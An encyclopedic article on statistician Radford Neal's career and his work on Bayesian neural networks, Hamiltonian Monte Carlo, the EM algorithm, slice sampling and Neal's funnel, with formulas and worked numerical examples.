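# Radford Neal: his career and his work on Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo sampling, codes and software

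## Education, posts and the sampling problem behind his research

Radford M. Neal (born 1956) is a Canadian statistician and computer scientist and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Most of his research concerns Bayesian statistics, which uses probabilities to express uncertainty about a model's unknowns, and the random simulations that make Bayesian calculations feasible. He showed how to treat neural networks as Bayesian models. He also brought a simulation method from physics, now called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, into statistics and developed two more methods, slice sampling and annealed importance sampling. In addition, he helped revive a neglected family of error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise, and wrote pqR, a faster interpreter for the statistical programming language R.

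### Calgary and Toronto

Neal worked in software before moving into statistics. He received a BSc from the University of Calgary in 1977 and an MSc there in 1980, with the thesis "An Editor for Trees" under David Hill. According to the chronology on his University of Toronto site, he then worked on and off as a software engineer until 1989. Some of the jobs supported academic projects in programming languages, distributed computing and computer graphics. Others were industrial, including work on production accounting and audio signal processing. He also taught part-time at Calgary during this period.

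He was already publishing. The first paper listed on his University of Toronto pages, from 1982, describes a method for showing continuous-tone pictures on a display that has only black and white. Later papers cover a system for prototyping distributed software and, in 1987, arithmetic coding, a way of compressing data. The first listed work about inference is an unpublished 1989 manuscript on the computational complexity of inferring taxonomies.

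In 1989 Neal began a PhD in computer science at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research. His thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, applied Bayesian inference to neural networks, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the computation. Neal dates his doctorate to 1994 and the end of his professorship to 2016, while some other accounts give 1995 and 2017.

He became an assistant professor in statistics and computer science at Toronto in 1995, an associate professor in 1999 and a full professor in 2001. From 2003 to 2016 he held a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research post, in statistics and machine learning. He has also consulted since 1990 on mass spectrometry, biomedical data and tracing atmospheric contamination to its sources. Since retiring, he has issued technical reports on sampling in 2020, 2023 and 2024, the last 84 pages long.

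Longhai Li, one of his doctoral students, wrote *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007), a thesis on models with thousands of input variables, or features. Researchers with measurements on thousands of genes often keep only the few that correlate best with a disease in their sample, and then fit a model to those. Some useless genes pass this filter by luck, so the disease looks more predictable than it is. Li corrects for this by conditioning on both the retained data and the fact that many other features failed the filter. The second half of the thesis concerns models in which every combination of features gets its own parameter. Many combinations take identical values in every training case, so the fit to those cases depends only on the sum of their parameters, and a single parameter can replace the whole group.

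Neal also published repeatedly with other researchers who worked on related subjects. He worked with Sonia Jain on clustering models that don't fix the number of clusters in advance, with Babak Shahbaba on classification when the classes form a hierarchy (such as gene functions), and with Alexander Shestopaloff on inferring the hidden states of systems that change over time.

### Posteriors, sampling and the 1993 review

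Nearly all of this work runs into the same computation. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, the probability distribution over a model's unknowns before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible setting of those unknowns. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns once the data are in:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

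Here $\theta$ stands for the unknowns and $D$ for the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Three tosses all come up heads. The likelihood is 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the weighted one, so the posterior probability that the coin is weighted is 0.512/(0.125 + 0.512), or about 80%. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions for both coins in proportion to their posterior probabilities, rather than using only the likelier coin. This gives heads a chance of about 74%.

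With two candidate coins, the average has two terms. With continuous unknowns, it becomes an integral over all of them, and so does $p(D)$, the normalizing constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. Only a few simple models allow an exact solution. Approximating the integrals on a grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. For a network with 100 weights, a grid of just ten values per weight has $10^{100}$ points, and the posterior is negligible at almost all of them.

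The Monte Carlo alternative is to draw a few thousand settings of $\theta$ at random from the posterior and average their predictions. If the draws are independent, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, whatever the number of dimensions. But there is usually no direct way to draw from a complicated distribution in many dimensions.

While still a doctoral student, Neal addressed this difficulty in *Probabilistic Inference Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (1993), which runs to 144 pages and was written for researchers in artificial intelligence. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces independent draws with a chain of random steps through the space of unknowns. Each step depends only on the current position, and the rules for stepping make the chain settle into the desired distribution. Physicists had used one such method, the Metropolis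 algorithm, for some forty years, but statisticians had taken up a related method, Gibbs sampling, only in the few years before Neal wrote. In a 1998 roundtable, *Markov Chain Monte Carlo in Practice*, Kass, Carlin and colleagues, Neal among them, described a burst of applied Bayesian work during the 1990s, most of which relied on MCMC.

In a Metropolis update, the program proposes a new state, for instance by adding a small random amount to each unknown, with a move and its reverse equally likely to be proposed. It then computes prior times likelihood for the current and proposed states. If the proposal is at least as probable as the current state, the program moves there. If the proposal is half as probable, the program accepts it half the time, by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and moving only if the number is below 0.5. After a rejection, it stays at the current state and counts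 that state again in the average. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the normalizing constant, which nobody can compute, cancels.

An example with two states shows why the rule gives the right answer. Let state A have probability 2/3 and state B 1/3, and let the program always propose the other state. From B it always moves to A, and from A it moves to B half the time. If the chain is in A with probability 2/3, the probability of moving from A to B is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the probability of moving from B to A is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. These are equal, so the distribution doesn't change. If the chain instead starts in A, its probability of being in A at successive steps is 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, and it converges to 2/3.

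Gibbs sampling involves no rejections. It replaces the unknowns one at a time, drawing each from its distribution given the current values of the others. This is convenient when those distributions have a simple form, as they do in many standard statistical models.

Both methods are correct in the long run, but they can take a long time to get there. Suppose two unknowns each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so that the posterior is a long thin ridge. Once the first unknown is fixed, the second can vary by only about 0.14, so Gibbs sampling moves along the ridge in small steps and needs about 50 rounds before its position is largely independent of where it started. Metropolis updates do no better. Large proposals mostly land off the ridge and are rejected, while small ones move back and forth. Both methods therefore follow a random walk, which has no consistent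 direction and takes about 10,000 steps to cover a distance of 100 steps. In much of his later research, Neal tried to eliminate this behaviour.

The review already pointed to one possible solution, a technique from physics then called hybrid Monte Carlo, which combines the Metropolis rule with a simulation of moving particles. It also covered simulated annealing, which uses Markov chains to search for good solutions to optimization problems, and algorithms that estimate the size of sets too large to count. Other people had developed the methods, and Neal aimed to introduce this scattered literature to readers who had seen little of it. He worked through examples of reasoning in expert systems, discovering hidden classes in data, and Bayesian learning for neural networks.

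### The EM algorithm and the Helmholtz machine

In the same year Neal and Hinton drafted a paper on a different approach to unobserved quantities, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. EM looks for the single setting of the parameters that makes the observed data most probable, so it is not a Bayesian method in the sense above. It suits models in which learning would be easy if the hidden variables were visible, according to lecture slides from the University of Oxford. Suppose a file lists the heights of people from two populations but doesn't record who belongs to which. EM guesses the average height of each population and then repeats two steps. The E step computes the probability that each person belongs to each population, given the current guess. The M step re-estimates the averages, weighting each person's height by those probabilities.

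Textbook treatments had the E step as a preparation for the M step. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps climb the same hill. Write $x$ for the observed data, $z$ for the hidden variables, $\theta$ for the parameters, and $q$ for any distribution over $z$, right or wrong. The function is

$$F(q, \theta) = E_q[\log p(x, z \mid \theta)] + H(q)$$

The first term is the average, over hidden values drawn from $q$, of the log probability of the complete data. The second is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is. Physicists will recognize $F$ as a free energy with its sign reversed. Because $p(x, z \mid \theta)$ equals $p(x \mid \theta)$ times $p(z \mid x, \theta)$, the same function can be rearranged:

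$$F(q, \theta) = \log p(x \mid \theta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x, \theta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So $F$ can never exceed the log-likelihood $\log p(x \mid \theta)$, which EM is meant to maximize.

The E step holds $\theta$ fixed and chooses the $q$ that maximizes $F$. The log-likelihood does not depend on $q$, so the best choice is the one that makes the divergence zero, which is the true distribution of the hidden variables given the data. $F$ then equals the log-likelihood. The M step holds $q$ fixed and chooses the $\theta$ that maximizes $F$. The entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so this means maximizing only the first term. Since $F$ equaled the log-likelihood before the M step and can never exceed it, the log-likelihood goes up at least as much as $F$ does.

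This argument doesn't require either step to fully maximize $F$. For example, if an observation has two possible hidden values whose joint probabilities with the data are 0.3 and 0.1, the log-likelihood is log 0.4, or −0.916. An even split, $q$ = (0.5, 0.5), gives $F$ = −1.060. A full E step moves $q$ to (0.75, 0.25) and raises $F$ to the log-likelihood, −0.916. A partial E step that stops at (0.6, 0.4) still raises $F$ to −0.970.

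This matters most when there are many data points. If the points are independent, $F$ is a sum with one term for each point (Banerjee, 2007, lecture slides, *Mixture Models, EM, Exponential Families*), so an algorithm can work on one term at a time. With 10,000 heights, ordinary EM revises all 10,000 membership probabilities before it updates the averages. The incremental version revises one person's probabilities, replaces that person's old contribution to the averages with the new one, and uses the improved averages for the next person. Neal and Hinton found that it converged faster on a mixture problem of this kind. They also described a sparse variant for cases where only a few hidden values are plausible for any given point. It updates the probabilities of the plausible values often and those of the rest only occasionally.

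Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin had already allowed for partial M steps when they named the EM algorithm in 1977. In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, a short note on Neal and Hinton's paper, McCarthy credits them with the first formal treatment of partial E steps. Partial steps have a slightly weaker guarantee than ordinary EM. They never lower $F$, but the log-likelihood can fall along the way, and $F$ can keep rising yet level off below a peak. Later analysis showed that, under mild assumptions, incremental EM does converge to a stationary point of the likelihood.

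Hinton's group also used this function in neural networks. Neal's earlier method for training networks with random hidden units had used Gibbs sampling, which is slow, to find plausible hidden states for each input. The Helmholtz machine (1995), by Peter Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Richard Zemel, replaces the sampling with a second set of connections. The network's generative connections run downward and describe how hidden causes produce an input. The added recognition connections run upward and supply $q$ in a single pass.

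The wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton, Dayan, Brendan Frey and Neal published the same year, trains both sets. In the wake phase, a real input drives the network upward, and the generative connections change so that each layer better reconstructs the one below it. This raises $F$ with $q$ held fixed, like a partial M step. In the sleep phase, the network runs downward to invent an input, and the recognition connections learn to recover the hidden states that produced it. This phase only approximates an E step. It trains on invented inputs, which look little like real ones early in learning, and it minimizes the divergence with its two distributions swapped, so $F$ need not rise. The recognition connections also treat the units within a layer as independent given the layer below, so they cannot represent that exactly one of two causes is present.

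The method worked fairly well despite this. The group trained ten networks on small images of handwritten digits, one network per digit, and classified each new image by the network that gave it the shortest description. The error rate was 4.8%, against 6.7% for matching each image to its nearest neighbour in the training set and 5.6% at best for a conventional network trained on the labels.

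## Bayesian neural networks and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Neal's thesis is about the most familiar kind of neural network, which predicts an output from some inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and location. Ordinary training finds a single setting of the network's weights that fits the training examples well. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and its prediction is the average of the network's outputs over that distribution.

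Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* addresses two difficulties in applying Bayesian methods to neural networks. The first is that a prior over weights has no obvious connection to what people know about the problem, since they have no beliefs about, say, the weight from the third input to the fourteenth hidden unit. The second is that averaging over the posterior requires integrating over every weight in the network. Neal worked out what the prior implies about the functions the network computes, and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the integral. Springer published a revised version with new material as a book of the same title in 1996.

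### Infinitely wide networks

Take a network with one layer of $H$ hidden units and a single output. Hidden unit $j$ computes some function $h_j(x)$ of the inputs, for instance the tanh of a weighted sum, and the output is a bias plus a weighted sum of the hidden units:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j h_j(x)$$

Under the prior, the bias $b$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$, each output weight $v_j$ has mean zero and variance $\omega^2/H$, and the weights into each hidden unit come from one common distribution. Each random draw of all the weights from this prior produces a function $f$, so the prior over weights is also a prior over functions. People do have opinions about how large or how smooth a function should be.

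At a fixed input $x$, the sum has $H$ independent terms, each with mean zero and variance $(\omega^2/H)\,E[h(x)^2]$. By the central limit theorem, their total approaches a Gaussian distribution as $H$ grows. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the products of terms from different hidden units average to zero, because the output weights are independent with mean zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[f(x), f(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2 E[h(x)h(x')]$$

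The same theorem in several dimensions implies that the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Neal (1994) first published the result in a technical report, "Priors for infinite networks", which became a chapter of his thesis.

Suppose $\sigma_b^2 = 1$, $\omega^2 = 4$ and $E[h(x)^2] = 0.5$. The output variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 for any number of hidden units. If each output weight had variance 4 regardless of width, a network with 10,000 hidden units would have an output variance of 1 + 10,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 20,001, and typical outputs would be in the hundreds. Dividing the weight variance by the width has since become the default, according to *Trace-Class Gaussian Priors for Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks with MCMC* (Sell and Singh, 2020).

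In the limit, one can make predictions without using any weights. Suppose a second input $x'$ has $E[h(x)h(x')] = 0.4$, which gives a covariance of 2.6. If the function is known to equal 1.5 at $x$, the usual formula for Gaussian variables predicts 2.6/3 × 1.5 = 1.3 at $x'$, and the standard deviation there falls from 1.73 to 0.86. The choice of hidden unit controls how the functions look between data points. Tanh units give smooth functions, while units that switch abruptly between values give jagged ones that resemble Brownian motion.

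Neal's argument shows that the limit exists, but using it requires a formula for $E[h(x)h(x')]$. Williams derived one for two common types of hidden unit in *Computing with Infinite Networks* (1996). With this formula, predictions from an infinite network take time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples. This is fast for modest data sets, and Williams pointed out the apparent paradox that an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one. Neal also worked directly on Gaussian processes, and his University of Toronto publication list includes a 1997 report on using them for regression and classification, with software.

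The result also implies that there is no statistical reason to limit a network's size, because with scaled priors, adding hidden units beyond a certain point barely changes the prior over functions. The standard advice was to keep networks small when data are scarce, since a large network can fit the noise, but in Neal's experiments large networks with such priors did well on small data sets. This reasoning depends on averaging over the posterior and doesn't apply to a large network trained to one best-fitting setting of its parameters.

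### What happens to the hidden units

One objection to the Gaussian limit is that no single hidden unit matters in it, whereas much of the appeal of neural networks is that hidden units can learn to represent useful features of the data. In the example above, with 10,000 hidden units, each output weight has a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 1.73 for the output. In a network with two outputs, both use the same hidden units, but their output weights are independent. In the limit the outputs are independent too, so learning about one does not help with the other.

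Neal raised this problem himself in the thesis. He argued that if individual units are to represent features, some of them must keep sizable output weights however wide the network becomes, and this requires a prior with infinite variance. He therefore also studied heavy-tailed priors, such as the Cauchy distribution, which produce occasional very large weights. If each output weight has a Cauchy distribution with scale $1/H$, the expected number of weights larger than 1 in size is about 0.64 at any large width, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one unit has a big effect. Under the Gaussian prior with 10,000 units, a weight that large would be 50 standard deviations from zero. The central limit theorem doesn't apply to variables with infinite variance, and under the Cauchy prior the functions converge to a non-Gaussian process. For networks with several hidden layers, Neal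 thought a combination of Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors looked most interesting.

Sell and Singh keep the Gaussian distribution but give the units in a layer unequal variances, which shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Early units then remain important even in an infinitely wide network. Adding units also leaves the prior for the existing ones unchanged, unlike under the $\omega^2/H$ rule. However, the units are no longer interchangeable, and the user must choose how fast the variances shrink.

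Neal and the physicist David MacKay also developed automatic relevance determination, a prior that allows the program to infer which inputs matter. Each input has its own standard deviation for all the weights leading out of it, and the program infers these standard deviations from the data along with the weights. Suppose one input needs weights of around 2 and nine others are useless. A single shared standard deviation would settle near 0.63, which is too small for the useful input but large enough to let the others contribute noise. With separate standard deviations, those for the useless inputs can shrink towards zero, which shrinks their weights too. Neal found this effective in his thesis. All the inputs stay in the model throughout, so a wrong early guess about one of them can still be corrected.

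### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

A Bayesian neural network is of little use without a way to sample from the posterior distribution of its weights. These weights are often strongly correlated, which makes simple Metropolis updates explore the posterior by a slow random walk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids most of this random-walk behavior by giving the state momentum.

The physicists Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth introduced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in 1987 under the name hybrid Monte Carlo. They used it to simulate quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. Neal applied it to neural networks in a 1992 report, *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*. In his 2011 review chapter, *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, he writes that statistical applications of HMC began with his work on neural networks. The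 experiments below also come from that chapter.

Picture a frictionless puck sliding over a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. The puck's position $q$ stands for the weights, and the height of the surface is the potential energy $U(q)$, defined as minus the log of prior times likelihood. The program also invents a momentum $p$ for each weight, with kinetic energy $K(p)$, which is half the sum of the squared momenta if every mass is 1. The total energy is

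$$H(q, p) = U(q) + K(p)$$

(This $H$ is unrelated to the number of hidden units.) The program samples positions and momenta jointly, with probability density proportional to $e^{-H(q,p)}$. Since this equals $e^{-U(q)}$ times $e^{-K(p)}$, position and momentum are independent, and discarding the momenta leaves samples of the weights from the posterior.

Each iteration starts by drawing fresh momenta from a Gaussian distribution. The program then simulates the puck's motion for $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. A leapfrog step updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step and the momentum by another half:

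$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(q), \qquad q \leftarrow q + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(q)$$

Here $\nabla U$ is the gradient, or slope, of the surface. For a neural network, backpropagation computes it, as in ordinary training. At the end of the trajectory, the program reverses the momentum so that the same move would lead back to the start. It then treats the result as a Metropolis proposal and accepts it with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$.

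For a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, $U(q) = q^2/2$ and the gradient is $q$. If the simulation starts at $q = 0$ with $p = 1$, the energy is 0.5. In one step with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first half step leaves $p$ at 1, the position moves to 0.3, and the second half step reduces $p$ to 0.955. The energy is now 0.501, and the program would accept this move 99.9% of the time. An exact simulation would conserve energy, so it would never lead to a rejection.

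The method also needs fresh momenta, because the total energy hardly changes along a trajectory. Without them, a puck that started low on the surface could never climb higher than its initial energy allowed. Fresh momenta let it visit the less probable regions as often as their posterior probability implies.

The simple acceptance rule also requires the simulation to preserve volume. It compares probability densities at the start and end of the trajectory, which is valid only if the simulation doesn't expand or shrink regions in the space of positions and momenta. Euler's method, the most obvious way to simulate motion, updates position and momentum together from their old values. In the one-weight example, each Euler step with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ expands every region by 9%, and twenty steps expand it more than fivefold. A correct acceptance rule would have to include this factor, which for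 a network with 1,000 weights generally means finding the determinant of a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix. Each part of a leapfrog step, by contrast, changes only the positions or only the momenta, by an amount that depends on the other set. This slides slices of the space past one another, like cards in a deck, and leaves the volume exactly the same at any step size. Errors in the simulation therefore cause some rejections, but the samples still come from the right distribution in the long run.

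### Tests against the random walk

Neal demonstrated the method on Gaussian distributions, for which the right answers are known. In one example, two variables have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, so the probable region is a narrow diagonal ridge. A trajectory of 25 leapfrog steps, with a step size of 0.25, starts near the lower left end, moves steadily to the upper right and then turns back. Its final energy is 0.41 too high, which gives an acceptance probability of $e^{-0.41}$, or 0.66. The energy error rises and falls but doesn't accumulate, so long trajectories are feasible.

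With a correlation of 0.98, the ridge is about ten times as long as it is wide. If each step is about as long as the ridge is wide, HMC travels the length of the ridge in around ten steps and a random walk takes about 100. Random-walk Metropolis can still do about as well as HMC here if it makes huge proposals and accepts only 6% of them, because the few it accepts land somewhere almost unrelated to the starting point. According to Neal, this works only when the distribution is tightly constrained in just one direction.

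Neal regarded his 100-dimensional test as more typical. Its variables are independent, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. The smallest standard deviation limits the step size, and the largest determines how far the chain has to travel. Neal ran 1,000 iterations of HMC with 150 leapfrog steps each, and gave random-walk Metropolis 150 updates per iteration to equalize the computing time. Both methods ran at close to their best settings. HMC rejected 13% of its proposals, and random-walk Metropolis rejected 75%. The errors in HMC's estimates of the means were about ten times smaller, except for the few variables with the smallest standard deviations. To match this, random-walk Metropolis would have needed a run about 100 times longer.

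The same test showed that HMC can go wrong when the step size is fixed. Neal varied the step size randomly by up to 20% around 0.013. When he fixed it at 0.013 instead, variables with standard deviations near 0.31 barely moved from one iteration to the next, because 150 steps took them through almost one full oscillation and nearly back to where they had started.

### Tuning and the No-U-Turn Sampler

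Neal called the need to choose $\varepsilon$ and $L$ a practical impediment to using HMC. Trajectories that are too short bring back the random walk, and ones that are too long double back and waste computation. He advised trying 100 steps on a fairly difficult problem, then 1,000 if successive states were still strongly correlated.

The step size is more dangerous to get wrong. Above a certain limit, the simulated energy grows without bound and the program rejects nearly every proposal. This is easy to notice if the limit is the same everywhere, but it can differ between regions, as in Neal's funnel, a test distribution he devised for slice sampling. A step size that works well where the run begins may be too large for another region with a good share of the probability. The chain may then never enter that region, and the output can look fine while being badly wrong. Choosing the step size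 at random for each trajectory helps, since some of the choices will be small enough. HMC also has no special ability to jump between separate peaks of a distribution.

Later software automated much of the tuning. The No-U-Turn Sampler, by Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman, removes the need to choose $L$. It extends each trajectory forwards and backwards until the two ends begin to approach each other, then picks a state along the path in a way that preserves the correct distribution. During warm-up, it also adjusts the step size to reach a target acceptance rate. Stan, a statistical programming language first released in 2012, uses a version of this sampler and computes the gradients automatically from the user's description of the model, so researchers can use HMC without knowing the details of the leapfrog method. Stan still uses a single step size after warm-up, so regions with different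 step-size limits remain a problem, but it warns the user when the energy error becomes very large.

### The 2003 feature selection challenge

Neal and Jianguo Zhang won a contest at the 2003 NIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting, using Bayesian neural networks and a second Bayesian method, Dirichlet diffusion trees. Entrants had to classify examples in five data sets with between 500 and 100,000 input variables, many of which the organizers had added as decoys. Neal and Zhang first cut the inputs to at most a few hundred, either by testing each one separately or by combining them into a smaller set of summary variables. Their neural networks used automatic relevance determination and were trained by MCMC. Dirichlet diffusion trees classify examples by arranging them in a hierarchy of clusters.

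The win alone doesn't show how much the Bayesian averaging contributed, since the entrants also prepared their data differently. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman tested this in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009) by giving several other methods the same reduced sets of inputs. Bayesian networks still performed best, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and a combination of conventionally trained networks nearly matched them. The Bayesian networks also took far longer to run.

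### Bayesian networks at modern scale

Few people use HMC on large networks, mainly because of the computing time. Every leapfrog step needs the gradient over the entire training set, so a trajectory of 150 steps takes 150 passes through the data and yields one proposal. Conventional training updates the weights after each small batch of examples and often needs no more than a few hundred passes in total. Small batches are hard to combine with HMC because the noise in their gradients destroys the near-conservation of energy that keeps the acceptance rate high. Some variants use small batches anyway and skip the acceptance test, but their samples come only approximately from the posterior.

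Most current work on Bayesian neural networks therefore uses approximations that need less computation. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simple distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it by maximizing the same kind of function that Neal and Hinton used to explain EM. Independent Gaussians ignore correlations between weights and require two numbers per weight, a mean and a standard deviation. Another approach, the deep ensemble, trains several ordinary networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Researchers often use only the single most probable setting of the weights, as Sell and Singh noted, and so do no averaging.

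Memory is another constraint, and recent research has tried to reduce how much these networks need. In August 2026 McGill University announced a more compact kind of Bayesian network by Mame Diarra Touré and David Stephens, who had presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. In one experiment it predicted well with about 33 times fewer parameters than a common method of estimating uncertainty. Fewer parameters take less storage, but their number doesn't measure how close the approximation is to the true posterior.

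Neal has stayed with MCMC. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, a seminar at the Fields Institute in Toronto, Neal (2022) presented new experiments on networks with more than one hidden layer.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to run full HMC on a modern type of network. The experiment used 512 of Google's TPU processors, even though the image classifier had fewer than 300,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each proposal took about 70,000 leapfrog steps, and the complete experiment on this network took about 60 million passes through the training data. HMC's predictions were more accurate than those of a conventionally trained network or a deep ensemble on ordinary test images, but often worse than the conventionally trained network's on images corrupted by noise or blur.

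## Slice sampling, annealed importance sampling and later sampling research

Random-walk Metropolis and HMC both need a step size, and a single value may not suit the whole distribution. Slice sampling finds a suitable scale at each update. Neal described the method in a 1997 report. *Slice Sampling* (Neal, 2000) expanded the report and added the funnel, a test distribution that researchers still use. The *Annals of Statistics* published the final paper in 2003.

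### How a slice sampling update works

Slice sampling draws from a distribution by moving a point around the region under its density curve, alternating vertical and horizontal moves. If points are spread evenly over this region, more of them fall where the curve is high, so their horizontal positions follow the distribution. The method works even if the normalizing constant is unknown, because rescaling the curve doesn't change how the horizontal positions are distributed. From the current position $x$, the method draws a height uniformly between 0 and the curve's height $f(x)$. It then picks the next position from the "slice", the set of positions where the curve rises above the drawn height.

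Finding the slice is the hard part, because the program can only evaluate $f$ at one point at a time. Take $f(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$ and a current position of 1, where $f$ is 0.607. Suppose the program draws a height of 0.3. The slice is then every $x$ between −1.55 and 1.55, but the program doesn't have these endpoints. It places an interval of width 1 at random around the current position, say from 0.6 to 1.6, and then "steps out". The right end is already outside the slice, so the program leaves it there. The left end is inside, so the program moves it left one unit at a time, through −0.4 and −1.4, until it is outside the slice at −2.4.

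The program now draws a point uniformly from (−2.4, 1.6). If it draws −2.0, where $f$ is only 0.135, the point is outside the slice, so the program rejects it and shrinks the interval to (−2.0, 1.6). It repeats this until a point lands in the slice, which must happen eventually because the interval always contains the current position. If the second draw is 0.3, that becomes the new position.

The method is correct only if the reverse move is equally likely, so the program places the first interval at random. Starting from 0.3 at the same height, it could have placed the interval at (−0.4, 0.6). Stepping out would again have given (−2.4, 1.6), and a failed draw at −2.0 would have shrunk it in the same way. If the curve has several peaks, the slice may be in separate pieces and stepping out may miss some of them. The samples still come from the right distribution in the long run, but the chain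 may take longer to explore it.

Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang had used auxiliary variables of this kind in physics in 1987, before Neal did. Paul Damien, Jon Wakefield and Stephen Walker were developing a related approach to Bayesian problems at the same time as Neal. Their approach often uses a separate height for each data point, which makes the slice easy to compute but can make the steps tiny. With 10,000 Gaussian observations, the heights confine the unknown mean to a range of about 1/10,000, while its posterior is about 1/100 wide, so a random walk needs on the order of 10,000 updates to cross the posterior. Neal used a single height, although this required extra work to search for the slice.

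That work takes several evaluations of $f$ per update, where Metropolis needs one. Campbell (2026), in *Optimal Slice-Adaptive Tuning of Hybrid Slice Sampling*, derived the exact average for slices that consist of a single interval. If the slice is $r$ times as wide as the starting interval, stepping out and shrinking need on average

$$1 + r + 2(r+1)\log(1 + 1/r)$$

evaluations. In the example $r$ is about 3.1 and the average is 6.4; the update above took seven. The minimum is about 4.7, when the starting interval is 1.358 times as wide as the slice. A starting interval 100 times too wide costs only about 10 evaluations, because failed draws shrink it quickly. One that is 100 times too narrow costs about 103.

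Neal also proposed a "doubling" procedure, which expands a narrow interval much faster but requires an extra check before accepting a point. For automatic use, Campbell recommends a more efficient version of doubling and a way to learn a good starting width from earlier updates.

The usual approach with many variables is to apply this update to each in turn. The update needs no gradients, and unlike Gibbs sampling it doesn't require a special method for drawing from each conditional distribution. This suits software that builds samplers automatically, and the Bayesian package WinBUGS was using slice sampling in some situations by 2000. But when variables are strongly correlated, one-at-a-time updates move in small steps. Neal proposed variants that suppress the random walk, including one that bounces off the edges of a multidimensional slice. His preliminary results suggested that this last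 method was less efficient than well-tuned HMC.

### Neal's funnel

The funnel has ten variables. One of them, $v$, sets the scale of the other nine:

$$v \sim N(0, 3^2), \qquad x_i \mid v \sim N(0, e^{v}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 9$$

Here $3^2$ and $e^v$ are variances, and the $x_i$ are independent given $v$. Each $x_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.135 when $v$ is −4 and 42.5 when $v$ is 7.5, so the distribution has a narrow neck and a very wide mouth. Similar shapes arise in hierarchical models. For example, the $x_i$ might be the individual effects of nine subjects in a study, with $v$ the log of their variance.

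Since $v$ is Gaussian, it's easy to check a sampler's results. Neal first ran 20 million Metropolis updates, each proposing a change to all ten variables with a standard deviation of 1, and recorded $v$ after every 10,000 updates. About 96 of the 2,000 recorded values should have been below −5, but none were.

The cause is the very low acceptance rate in the neck. The chance that a proposal puts all nine $x_i$ within their narrow range is roughly $0.135^9$, or about 1.5 in 100 million, when $v$ is −4. A chain that enters the neck therefore stays there for a very long time. Since it must spend the right share of its time there in the long run, it must also enter very rarely.

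The output showed little sign of this. From the 1,198th recorded value, $v$ stuck near −3.3 for 25 values in a row, which might have made a careful user suspicious, but a user who had stopped after 1,000 values would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

Metropolis updates of one variable at a time sampled the neck well but had trouble in the mouth, where a random walk with steps of about 1 needs tens of thousands of updates to cross the range of a single $x_i$. The run should have produced about 12 values of $v$ above 7.5. It produced none in the first half and then 17 in a row, so it was mostly luck that the total was roughly right.

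Slice sampling, also applied one variable at a time and with about the same computing time, sampled both large and small values of $v$ well. It did better than any of the Metropolis methods for large values, and perhaps slightly worse than one-at-a-time Metropolis for small ones. Updates took 12.7 evaluations on average, and a few took more than 100. A version of slice sampling that changed all ten variables together sampled the extremes poorly, so some of the success probably comes from updating variables one at a time, which suits the funnel because the $x_i$ are independent given $v$.

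Researchers in 2026 were still using the funnel, often to test methods that rely on gradients. In *Locally adaptive step sizes for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods*, Tran, Kleppe and Bou-Rabee (2026) found that HMC with a fixed step size of about 0.4 accepts 70% of its proposals on the ten-variable funnel. That rate seems good, but the samples are biased because HMC rarely visits the neck. They divide each trajectory into equal stretches of simulated time and take more, smaller leapfrog steps in a stretch where the error would otherwise be large. Standard HMC has to reject the proposal if the reversed trajectory would have chosen different step sizes. With the adaptive steps, HMC recovered a standard deviation for $v$ of 2.9 to 3.0.

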